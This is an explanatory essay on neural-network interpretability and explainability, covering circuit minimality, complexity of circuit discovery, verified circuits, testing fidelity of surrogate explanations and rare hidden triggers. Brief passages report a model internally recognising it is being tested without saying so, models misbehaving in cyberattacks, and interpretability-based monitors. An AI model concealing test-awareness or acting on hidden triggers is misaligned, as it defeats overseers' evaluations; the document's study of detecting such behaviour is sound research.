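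Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) contains a small example of such an explanation, which the company presents as preliminary. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 questions in a two-choice test correctly. When each question came with a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. The researchers traced the drop to features that detect harm, which interact with a refusal feature and make the model attend less to the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%. This is good evidence that the feature causes most of the wrong answers on these questions, but it doesn't show what the feature does in other prompts.

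The results below concern a trained network whose output is the target. They differ in whether a circuit has to work on a few inputs or on all of them.

### A network with six parts

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use a tiny network to show that "the smallest circuit" can mean several things. The network has two binary inputs, A and B, and six internal parts.

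| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| 1 | B |
| 2 and 3 | A |
| 4 and 5 | A xor B |
| 6 | always 0 |

The output is the xor of all six values. Parts 2 and 3 cancel out, as do parts 4 and 5, so the output is B. We remove a part by setting its value to 0. A circuit is faithful if it still gives the network's output, in this case for all four combinations of A and B.

| Parts kept | What we can still remove | Name |
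|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | part 6, but not part 1 | quasi-minimal |
| 1 to 5 | no single part, but some pairs, such as 2 and 3 | locally minimal |
| 2 and 4 | nothing | subset-minimal |
| 1 | nothing, and no other circuit is smaller | cardinally minimal |

Hadad and colleagues give parts 1 to 5 as their example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal. But removing any one of the five changes the output, so the circuit is also locally minimal.

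Of the 64 possible sets of parts, 16 are faithful, and five of those are subset-minimal: part 1 alone, and the four pairs that combine part 2 or 3 with part 4 or 5. These five sets give different accounts of the network. In one, it copies B, and in another, it computes A xor (A xor B). The network has only one minimal determining set of inputs, {B}, but the uniqueness proof for inputs does not carry over to internal parts.

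Adding a part can also break a faithful circuit. Part 1 is faithful on its own, but adding part 2 makes the circuit compute A xor B instead. Searching for a small set of inputs is easier in this respect, because a set that determines the target still determines it when we add another input.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out how hard such searches are for multilayer perceptrons, where a circuit is a set of neurons. In the table, "local" means the answer has to hold for given inputs, and "global" means it has to hold for all possible inputs.

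| Question | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit: can at most k neurons reproduce the output on their own? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Ablation: can removing at most k neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Patching: can at most k neurons, with their values copied from another run, force that run's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Necessary circuit: do some k neurons include at least one from every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
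| Robustness: does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a given group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Counting: how many sufficient circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Quasi-minimal circuit: find a sufficient circuit and one neuron it cannot lose | polynomial | open |
| Concept neurons: which neurons respond strongly to one set of inputs and not to another? | polynomial | open |

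The smallest determining set of a network's inputs is easier to find globally than locally. Sufficient circuits are easier to find locally, because we can check a circuit on one given input by running it once, while a global circuit has to match the network on every input.

The proof that the local question is NP-hard turns a graph into a network. For example, a graph might have four points a, b, c and d, joined by the lines ab, ac, bc and cd. Its network has ten neurons: one input, one for each point, one for each line and one output. The input neuron switches on all the point neurons. A line neuron switches on only if the neurons for both its endpoints are on, and the output is 1 if at least three line neurons are on.

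Eight of these neurons can still produce the output 1. A circuit of that size needs the input neuron, the output neuron and three line neurons, which leaves room for three point neurons. It therefore exists only if three of the lines connect just three points, forming a triangle, as the lines between a, b and c do. If we replace the line bc with bd, the graph has no triangle and the smallest circuit has nine neurons.

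In the same way, a larger network has a circuit of k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons exactly when its graph contains a clique of k points. For a clique of ten points, that is 57 neurons, however large the network is. These networks have only four layers and one input, and every connection has weight 0 or 1. The search is therefore W[1]-hard even when the network is shallow and both its weights and the circuit are small. It becomes tractable if the whole network is small, because a computer can then try every set of neurons.

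For global circuits, the proof uses a covering problem much like the one behind the shortest-formula result. The network evaluates a list of conditions, and every input satisfies at least one of them. The problem is to decide whether some k of those conditions are enough to cover all inputs.

Settling for a circuit close to the smallest size does not help much either. Under standard assumptions, Adolfi and colleagues rule out fast algorithms that always find a sufficient circuit within a fixed number of neurons, or any chosen percentage, of the smallest size. They also rule out several kinds of algorithms that may occasionally fail or take too long. These results still require the circuit's output to match the network's, and Adolfi and colleagues leave approximate outputs to future work.

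### The versions that are easy

A quasi-minimal circuit is easy to find for given inputs because the search needs few tests, about 20 for a million neurons. The algorithm puts the neurons in some order and removes the first half. If the rest still gives the right output, it removes more, and if not, it puts some back. It keeps halving the range until it finds a circuit that works but fails when one particular neuron is removed.

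The result can be as large as the whole network. In the six-part network, the algorithm first removes parts 1 to 3, which changes the output. It then removes only part 1, which also changes the output, and stops. It returns all six parts and identifies part 1 as indispensable.

A better order can give a smaller circuit, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest using the network's weights and gradients to choose the order. They also think quasi-minimality explains some successes of an automated method that Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023. That method goes through the components one at a time and removes each one if doing so has little effect on the output. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits.

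Checking robustness is manageable if the group of neurons is small. For 20 neurons and one input, a computer can test all 1,048,576 ways of removing some of them. Checking the global version is manageable only if the number of inputs is also small, because proving that even one neuron never matters can require testing every input.

Adolfi and colleagues argue that the gap between local and global circuits partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches a network on a test set but not elsewhere. Because of this gap, a good method for finding local circuits may be useless for finding global ones. But a circuit tested on only a few inputs can fail on others even when global circuits are easy to find, so these illusions are weak evidence that the difficulty of finding global circuits causes them.

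The hardness results also apply to the neurons of language models, because these models contain multilayer perceptrons. The results are for the worst case, and a trained network could have a structure that makes its circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues consider this possible but think the experiments so far are evidence against it. One such structure is redundancy, where many circuits produce the same behaviour. A search is then more likely to find one of them, but it is less clear which one explains the network.

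### Circuits with proofs

Researchers usually test a circuit on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead prove that its output stays close to the network's for every input in a continuous region. They join the network to a copy in which only the circuit is active, and feed the same input to both. A verification tool tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance. To find the circuit, they start with the full network and remove one part at a time, keeping each removal only if the tool can prove that the remaining circuit stays within that tolerance.

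They compared this method with an otherwise identical search that tested only sampled inputs. The parts were neurons in the network for handwritten digits. In the other three networks, they were filters, which are groups of neurons that detect a pattern anywhere in an image.

| Task | Parts in the network | Parts in sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that hold in the whole region | Parts in proved circuit | Time for proved circuit |
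|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sampled searches took less than a second on average, but most of their circuits failed somewhere in the region. Finding the proved circuits took a lot of computing time, but they needed at most about three more parts on average, so the explanations were only slightly longer.

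The region was small, though. Each circuit's guarantee covered only three images and slightly altered versions of them, so a circuit proved for three pictures of a cat may fail on another picture of a cat.

These circuits also had their removed parts fixed at 0, a value those parts might never take in normal use. In another experiment, Hadad and colleagues required a circuit to work with every combination of values that the removed parts can take on inputs from a continuous region. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits from two ordinary methods, which set removed parts to 0 or to their average, passed this test. The proved circuits passed by construction, but those for photographs kept an average of about 66 of 72 filters, so they were hardly simpler than the network. The circuits from the ordinary methods kept nearly as many.

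Requiring a circuit to withstand changes to both the inputs and the values of the removed parts also guarantees, under certain conditions, that adding a part to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Trying to remove each part once then gives a subset-minimal faithful circuit. One of these conditions is that the removed parts can take every combination of the values they take separately.

The six-part network does not meet this condition, because parts 2 and 3 are always equal. Suppose the removed parts take their values from a run on some other input. If we keep only part 1, the others still cancel out and the output is right. If we keep parts 1 and 2, part 2 has the current value of A but part 3 may have a different one, so they may no longer cancel out. Allowing parts 2 to 5 to take any combination of values would solve the problem, but we could remove only part 6. Like the assumption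 of independent inputs in earlier sections, the condition simplifies the theory but can exclude dependencies that a network relies on.

When adding parts never breaks a circuit, finding the smallest one is again a hitting-set problem. A blocking set is a set of parts whose removal makes the network's output wrong. The smallest faithful circuit is the smallest set that shares a part with every blocking set. Hadad and colleagues searched for blocking sets of up to three parts in the network for handwritten digits. The smallest set that shares a part with each of those may not be a faithful circuit, but no faithful circuit can be smaller. In some runs, the circuit from the one-at-a-time search was this size, which proves it was the smallest possible.

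The largest network in these experiments had 72 parts. Hadad and colleagues studied no circuits from language models. They report that verification tools can handle networks with a million parameters, but that transformers, the type of network behind language models, are still a major challenge.

### What research teams now aim for

In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the goal of interpretability to an MRI scan that "would fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". Since then, two leading teams have moved away from that goal.

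In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability", which means working directly on problems that matter for AI safety and measuring progress by experiment (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda cited as an influential example Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises that it is being tested.

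In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team used to focus on breaking neural networks down into interpretable components to fully understand their mechanisms. The team now prioritizes research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and describing how models think at different levels of abstraction.

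Lindsey's reasons include the needs of current safety work. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only a model's outputs may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Anthropic also needs to find out why its models have misbehaved, including in cyberattacks on real people and systems. Lindsey adds that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable.

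These reasons come from practice rather than from complexity results. In their work, researchers encountered the difficulty that Lindsey describes, and it could have many causes. The change of priorities is therefore not evidence that NP-hardness stopped the earlier programme.

Astral Codex Ten describes some practical problems with mapping a model's features. Teams that mapped the same model got different results. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. When researchers used such maps for tasks like detecting lies, simpler methods usually did at least as well.

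*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method for translating a language model's internal activity into text. The method trains two copies of a language model together. The first turns a list of internal activity values into a text description, and the second tries to reconstruct the values from that text alone. Training rewards more accurate reconstructions. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output.

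The reward depends on reconstruction and not directly on whether the description is true, so a description can be plausible but wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with other methods. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now uses monitors based on such tools in production, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Each description also covers only the model's activity at one point in one text, so an auditor can collect many without learning what the model would do on other inputs.

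Although some people have become more pessimistic about understanding whole networks, Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image model, almost no neurons were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with size and training data unchanged, 99% to 100% of them were. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, believes, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters.

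If Cammarata is right, researchers could study neurons directly instead of first training a second model to separate the features. They would still have to work out how the neurons combine. In the six-part network, we know exactly what every part computes, but five subset-minimal circuits still produce the same output.

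## Checking a global explanation and stating what it leaves out

A circuit, a surrogate tree and a short list of inputs are all claims about a model, and anyone who relies on one should check it first. The checks below are for a trained model whose output is the only target. The first step is to state exactly what the explanation claims. The next steps are to measure how often it agrees with the model, search for inputs where it fails, and prove the parts that matter most.

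### Stating the claim

A claim about a whole model can be tested if it specifies a rule, the inputs it covers and the error it allows. "The model approves people with little debt" is too vague. A testable claim would be "on applications like last year's, this decision tree matches the model's decision at least 95% of the time". A claim could instead cover only the rows of one data set, or every possible combination of input values.

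Rao distinguishes the expected error, averaged over a distribution of inputs, from the worst-case error, the largest on any input. A limit on the worst-case error also limits the average, but an explanation with a tiny average error can be completely wrong about a particular input. Random testing measures only the average, so a claim about every input needs either a proof or a test of all of them.

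### Measuring fidelity on fresh inputs

Suppose an explanation disagrees with the model on a share p of inputs. The chance that n independent random inputs show no disagreement is (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, that is just under 5%. So if 3,000 random inputs show no disagreement, the disagreement rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. When there are no disagreements, the upper limit is about 3/n, so making it ten times smaller takes ten times as many inputs. One disagreement in 3,000 raises the limit to 0.16%, and three raise it to 0.26%.

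A limit of 0.1% may still be too high. For a bank that handles two million applications a year, it allows 2,000 wrong explanations.

The calculation assumes that the test inputs were not used to build or repair the explanation. If someone repairs a tree after each disagreement and retests it on the same 3,000 inputs, perfect agreement is little evidence that the tree will agree with the model on other inputs. The inputs must also be independent, so 3,000 variations on 100 applications provide much less evidence than 3,000 separate applications. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, adds that test inputs must represent those a system will receive in use, which no sample size can guarantee.

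The 3/n limit also requires the tester to choose n in advance. People often keep testing until the results look good enough, which makes an ordinary confidence limit too optimistic. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit on the total probability of all kinds of failure not yet seen, which holds no matter when the tester stops. We can use it for explanations by treating each disagreement as a failure and sorting disagreements into kinds, such as "self-employed applicants with no credit history".

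The method works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that each test still has a probability of at least u of finding a new kind. Each test without a new kind multiplies the bettor's money by 1 + λu, where λ is the size of the bet, and each test with a new kind multiplies it by 1 + λ(u − 1). If the hypothesis is true, the bettor can't expect to gain, so a twentyfold gain is strong evidence against it whenever it occurs. With λ = 1 and u = 0.001, that gain takes about 3,000 tests in a row without a new kind. The full method needs somewhat more tests because it divides the money among different bet sizes and starting times.

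### Rare triggers

Suppose a credit model follows a simple rule, except that it approves any application in which 40 particular bits match a hidden pattern. If the bits are random and independent, an application matches with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 10⁻¹². The chance that 3,000 random tests include a match is about 1 in 370 million.

Having a 95% chance of seeing the trigger requires about 3.3 trillion tests. At a million runs a second, these would take 38 days, which is just about feasible for a small model. For a 60-bit pattern, testing would take about 110,000 years.

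Kaur calculates how far a run of tests with no failures can shift the odds between a given failure rate and half that rate. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, then 100,000 tests without a failure less than double the odds in favour of the lower rate. A more sensitive test can help, such as comparing the numerical risk scores behind a credit model's decisions, because a dependency may shift the score often but reverse the decision only rarely.

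Rare events still matter when a system has many users. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that outputs that are almost impossible to observe in testing will occur once a model is in public use. In a system that answers a billion requests a day, a one-in-a-million disagreement happens about 1,000 times a day. A hidden pattern also matters, however rarely it appears in random inputs, if someone who knows it can type it in.

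### Searching for counterexamples

A directed search checks the inputs where the explanation and the model are most likely to disagree, such as those near the thresholds of a surrogate tree or in groups with few training examples. One counterexample refutes a claim about all inputs. Finding none is weaker evidence, and how weak depends on whether the model's outputs show that the search is getting closer to a counterexample.

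The 40-bit trigger shows why. A sampler that sets each bit correctly 90% of the time would hit the pattern about once in 68 tries. It could then estimate the pattern's true probability by importance sampling, which gives each hit a very small weight. But the sampler first has to learn the correct values, and running the model gives no hint of them if the output stays the same until all 40 bits match.

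The network's internal activity may indicate how close an input is to a rare pattern. If a neuron adds up the bits that match the pattern, its value rises as the input gets closer. A search can then keep the half of its samples with the highest values, generate new samples from them, and repeat. Thirty rounds of this reach events with a probability of about one in a billion.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) set out this problem for small transformers and found that importance sampling and extrapolation from internal activity both beat random sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested a version of the repeated-selection method on outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. For the rarest outputs, searches through input texts often found no trigger and gave an estimate of zero,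 which a reader could easily mistake for evidence that no trigger exists.

The new method avoided most of these zeros. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat the best earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. The earlier method tends to overestimate, so it can be the better choice when missing a danger is worse than a false alarm. The new method generates internal activity from a fitted distribution that only approximates the real one, and it doesn't produce an input text that someone could run to confirm the result.

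### Proving what can be proved

Verification tools can settle some questions that testing cannot, such as whether an input ever affects the output. A single call can take exponential time, so it makes sense to check the most important claims first, such as that a model obeys a ban on using an applicant's sex. A proof of that claim rules out even rare cases in which the model uses the applicant's sex, but it does not cover software outside the model, such as a program that uses the applicant's sex to calculate another input.

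Proving that a list of dependencies is complete can be much harder than proving that each dependency on it holds. Even for a data table, checking whether the list is complete is coNP-complete when every column can be a target.

### From hardness to limited explainability

One argument that AI systems are inherently hard to explain is based on complexity results. Finding a complete explanation is NP-hard for neural networks, so, on this argument, nobody can completely explain the network that a particular bank uses.

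A worst-case theorem about a class of models doesn't establish how hard any given member is to explain, so the conclusion does not follow. For example, a network whose weights are all zero is in the same class and can be explained in one line. A single model cannot be NP-hard to explain, because some short program prints the right answer for that model. The difficulty is in finding that answer and knowing that it is right.

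Trained models may have structure that makes this easier, and parameterised complexity shows which kinds help. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) studies decision trees, rule lists, and voting ensembles of these. Its global explanations are conditions that guarantee a given output, not determining sets.

| Model | Easier | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| One decision tree | finding a condition with no unnecessary parts | finding the smallest condition, even when it is short |
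| Trees that vote | few trees, each with few leaves for its rarer output | many trees, even when all are tiny |
| Rule set or rule list | few rules | many rules, even with at most three tests per rule |

For a single tree, one can take the path to any leaf with the right output and drop its tests one at a time, keeping only those that are necessary. Finding the smallest condition takes more work, because a tree with 100 inputs has about 1.3 million possible conditions on at most three inputs, but about 2 × 10¹⁶ on at most ten.

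Rule lists are harder to explain than trees, although many people consider them simpler. Rules can overlap or leave some inputs uncovered, whereas every input reaches exactly one leaf of a tree. Checking whether a set of rules for the output 1 covers every input is equivalent to checking whether a logical formula is always true.

A more general theorem in the paper covers circuits with few majority gates, which output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. For these circuits, explanation is fixed-parameter tractable in the rank-width, a number that is small when the wiring is close to a tree. This doesn't yet give a practical method. For ten voting trees, each with five leaves for the rarer output, the paper's upper bound on the rank-width is about 3 × 10¹⁵. Ordyniak and colleagues also advise caution about drawing immediate practical conclusions from complexity results.

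Defenders of the hardness argument can still correctly make a more modest claim, that nobody is entitled to assume an explanation is complete without a proof that the model has helpful structure. We can count the trees and leaves in a small ensemble, but there is no comparable count for a large neural network. A neuron with a threshold behaves much like a majority gate, and the circuit theorem applies only to circuits with a fixed number of majority gates.

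### A limit that faster computers would not remove

Some explanations would mislead even with unlimited computation. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that give each input a score and are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output over some reference inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each take one input, each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a line from a reference input.

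Suppose the only input is income, the reference applicant earns 20,000, and the applicant who wants an explanation earns 60,000. The table gives the outputs of three models.

| Income | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 40,000 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 60,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 80,000 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Completeness forces the score for income to be 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 in all three models. But a higher income would raise the output for the applicant in the first model, lower it in the second and leave it unchanged in the third.

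The theorem generalises this to any two ways the output could respond to an input near a given example, such as rising and falling. Someone who sees only the scores has to say which is the case. Whatever method they use, the lowest chance of being right about a rising model and the lowest chance of being right about a falling one add up to at most 1, a total they could also reach by guessing without looking at the model.

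The proof works by changing the model far from the example, which alters the score but not the behaviour nearby. It therefore assumes that some reference inputs lie outside the neighbourhood, and that the class of models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour with straight pieces elsewhere, as ReLU networks can. It also assumes continuous inputs, though Bilodeau and colleagues write that it extends to discrete inputs with more than a few values. For linear models, the scores generally do reveal how the output responds.

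This is also a worst-case theorem, so it does not show that the scores for a particular model are misleading. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in more typical cases. For a simple family of randomly chosen curves, the sign of the score was wrong for between a quarter and a half of the models. They also trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables and three of images, and used SHAP and Integrated Gradients to predict whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. Both methods did little better than guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the example sometimes did much better on tables, but not on images.

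The theorem concerns single predictions, so it does not rule out every use of averaged scores as a global summary. It does undermine the common advice that raising an input will help if its average score is positive. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples in which exact SHAP scores are misleading about which inputs matter. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate limit, that no ranking of inputs that vary together can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

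Running the model on changed inputs avoids the problem. If the output cannot change too abruptly, about a dozen runs are enough to find out whether a small change in one input noticeably affects the output. For ten inputs that may change together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 runs are needed, and this number grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

### What each way out costs

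There are four main ways to make the task manageable, and each gives something up.

| Restriction | What it makes possible | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Use a simpler model, such as one tree | exact checks over all inputs in polynomial time | predictions may be less accurate |
| Cover fewer inputs, such as a fixed data set | a check of every covered input | no guarantee for other inputs |
| Report at most k inputs | for 20 inputs and k = 5, a search of 15,504 sets of five | no account of the other inputs' effects |
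| Accept a stated error | a limit of 0.1% from 3,000 clean tests | rare disagreements can remain |

Only the first option gives exact answers for every input without a search that may grow exponentially, but a bank has to choose it before building its model. A fixed data set works for any existing model and is most useful when it contains all the cases that matter, such as every application the bank received last year.

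Reporting fewer inputs keeps the search small only if the model itself has few inputs. With 200 inputs instead of 20, there are 2.5 billion sets of five.

It often helps to limit an explanation to a few inputs and state its error. Rao shows that for functions that change at a limited rate, the length of an explanation can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, but only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks. For example, a table that divides each input's range into ten steps has 100,000 cells for five inputs and 10²⁰ for 20.

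### A statement of scope for a credit model

Suppose a bank uses a neural network with 20 inputs to approve or decline loans. Some of these inputs are amounts, such as income and debt, so the bank cannot test every combination and has to combine several kinds of evidence. The bank explains the network with a 12-leaf surrogate tree that uses five inputs: income, debt, missed payments, length of credit history and loan amount. The figures in the statement below are invented.

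| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | The tree gives the network's decision for at least 96% of applications. |
| Model | The claim covers version 4 of the network, without the software that prepares its inputs. |
| Inputs covered | The claim covers applications like those of the past 12 months. |
| Fidelity | The tree and the network disagreed on 96 of 3,000 fresh applications (3.2%). The rate is below 3.9% with 95% confidence. |
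| Baseline | A rule that always approves would disagree with the network on 31% of the same applications. |
| Weakest group | For applicants with no credit history, they disagreed on 18 of 150 applications (12%). |
| Known counterexamples | The network declines large loans to people who moved in the past three months. The tree ignores this. |
| Proved | Changing only the recorded sex never changes the network's decision, whatever the permitted values of the other inputs. |
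| Relevant but left out | Ten inputs that do not appear in the tree can change the decision for some applicants. |
| Unsettled | The verification tool ran out of time on four other inputs, which may or may not be relevant. |
| Not checked | Nobody checked whether a different set of five inputs would give a more accurate tree. |

The weakest group has its own line because an applicant with no credit history should not rely on the 96%.

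The fidelity test also cannot rule out rare patterns of disagreement. A pattern that affects one application in 1,000 had a 95% chance of appearing at least once among the 3,000 tested, but one that affects one in a million had only a 0.3% chance. The proof about recorded sex does not have this limitation, but it does not rule out indirect discrimination.

The statement is valid only while its conditions hold. If the bank retrains the network, it has to repeat the tests and the proof. If it starts lending to a new group of customers, the proof still holds, but the fidelity figures may no longer be accurate.
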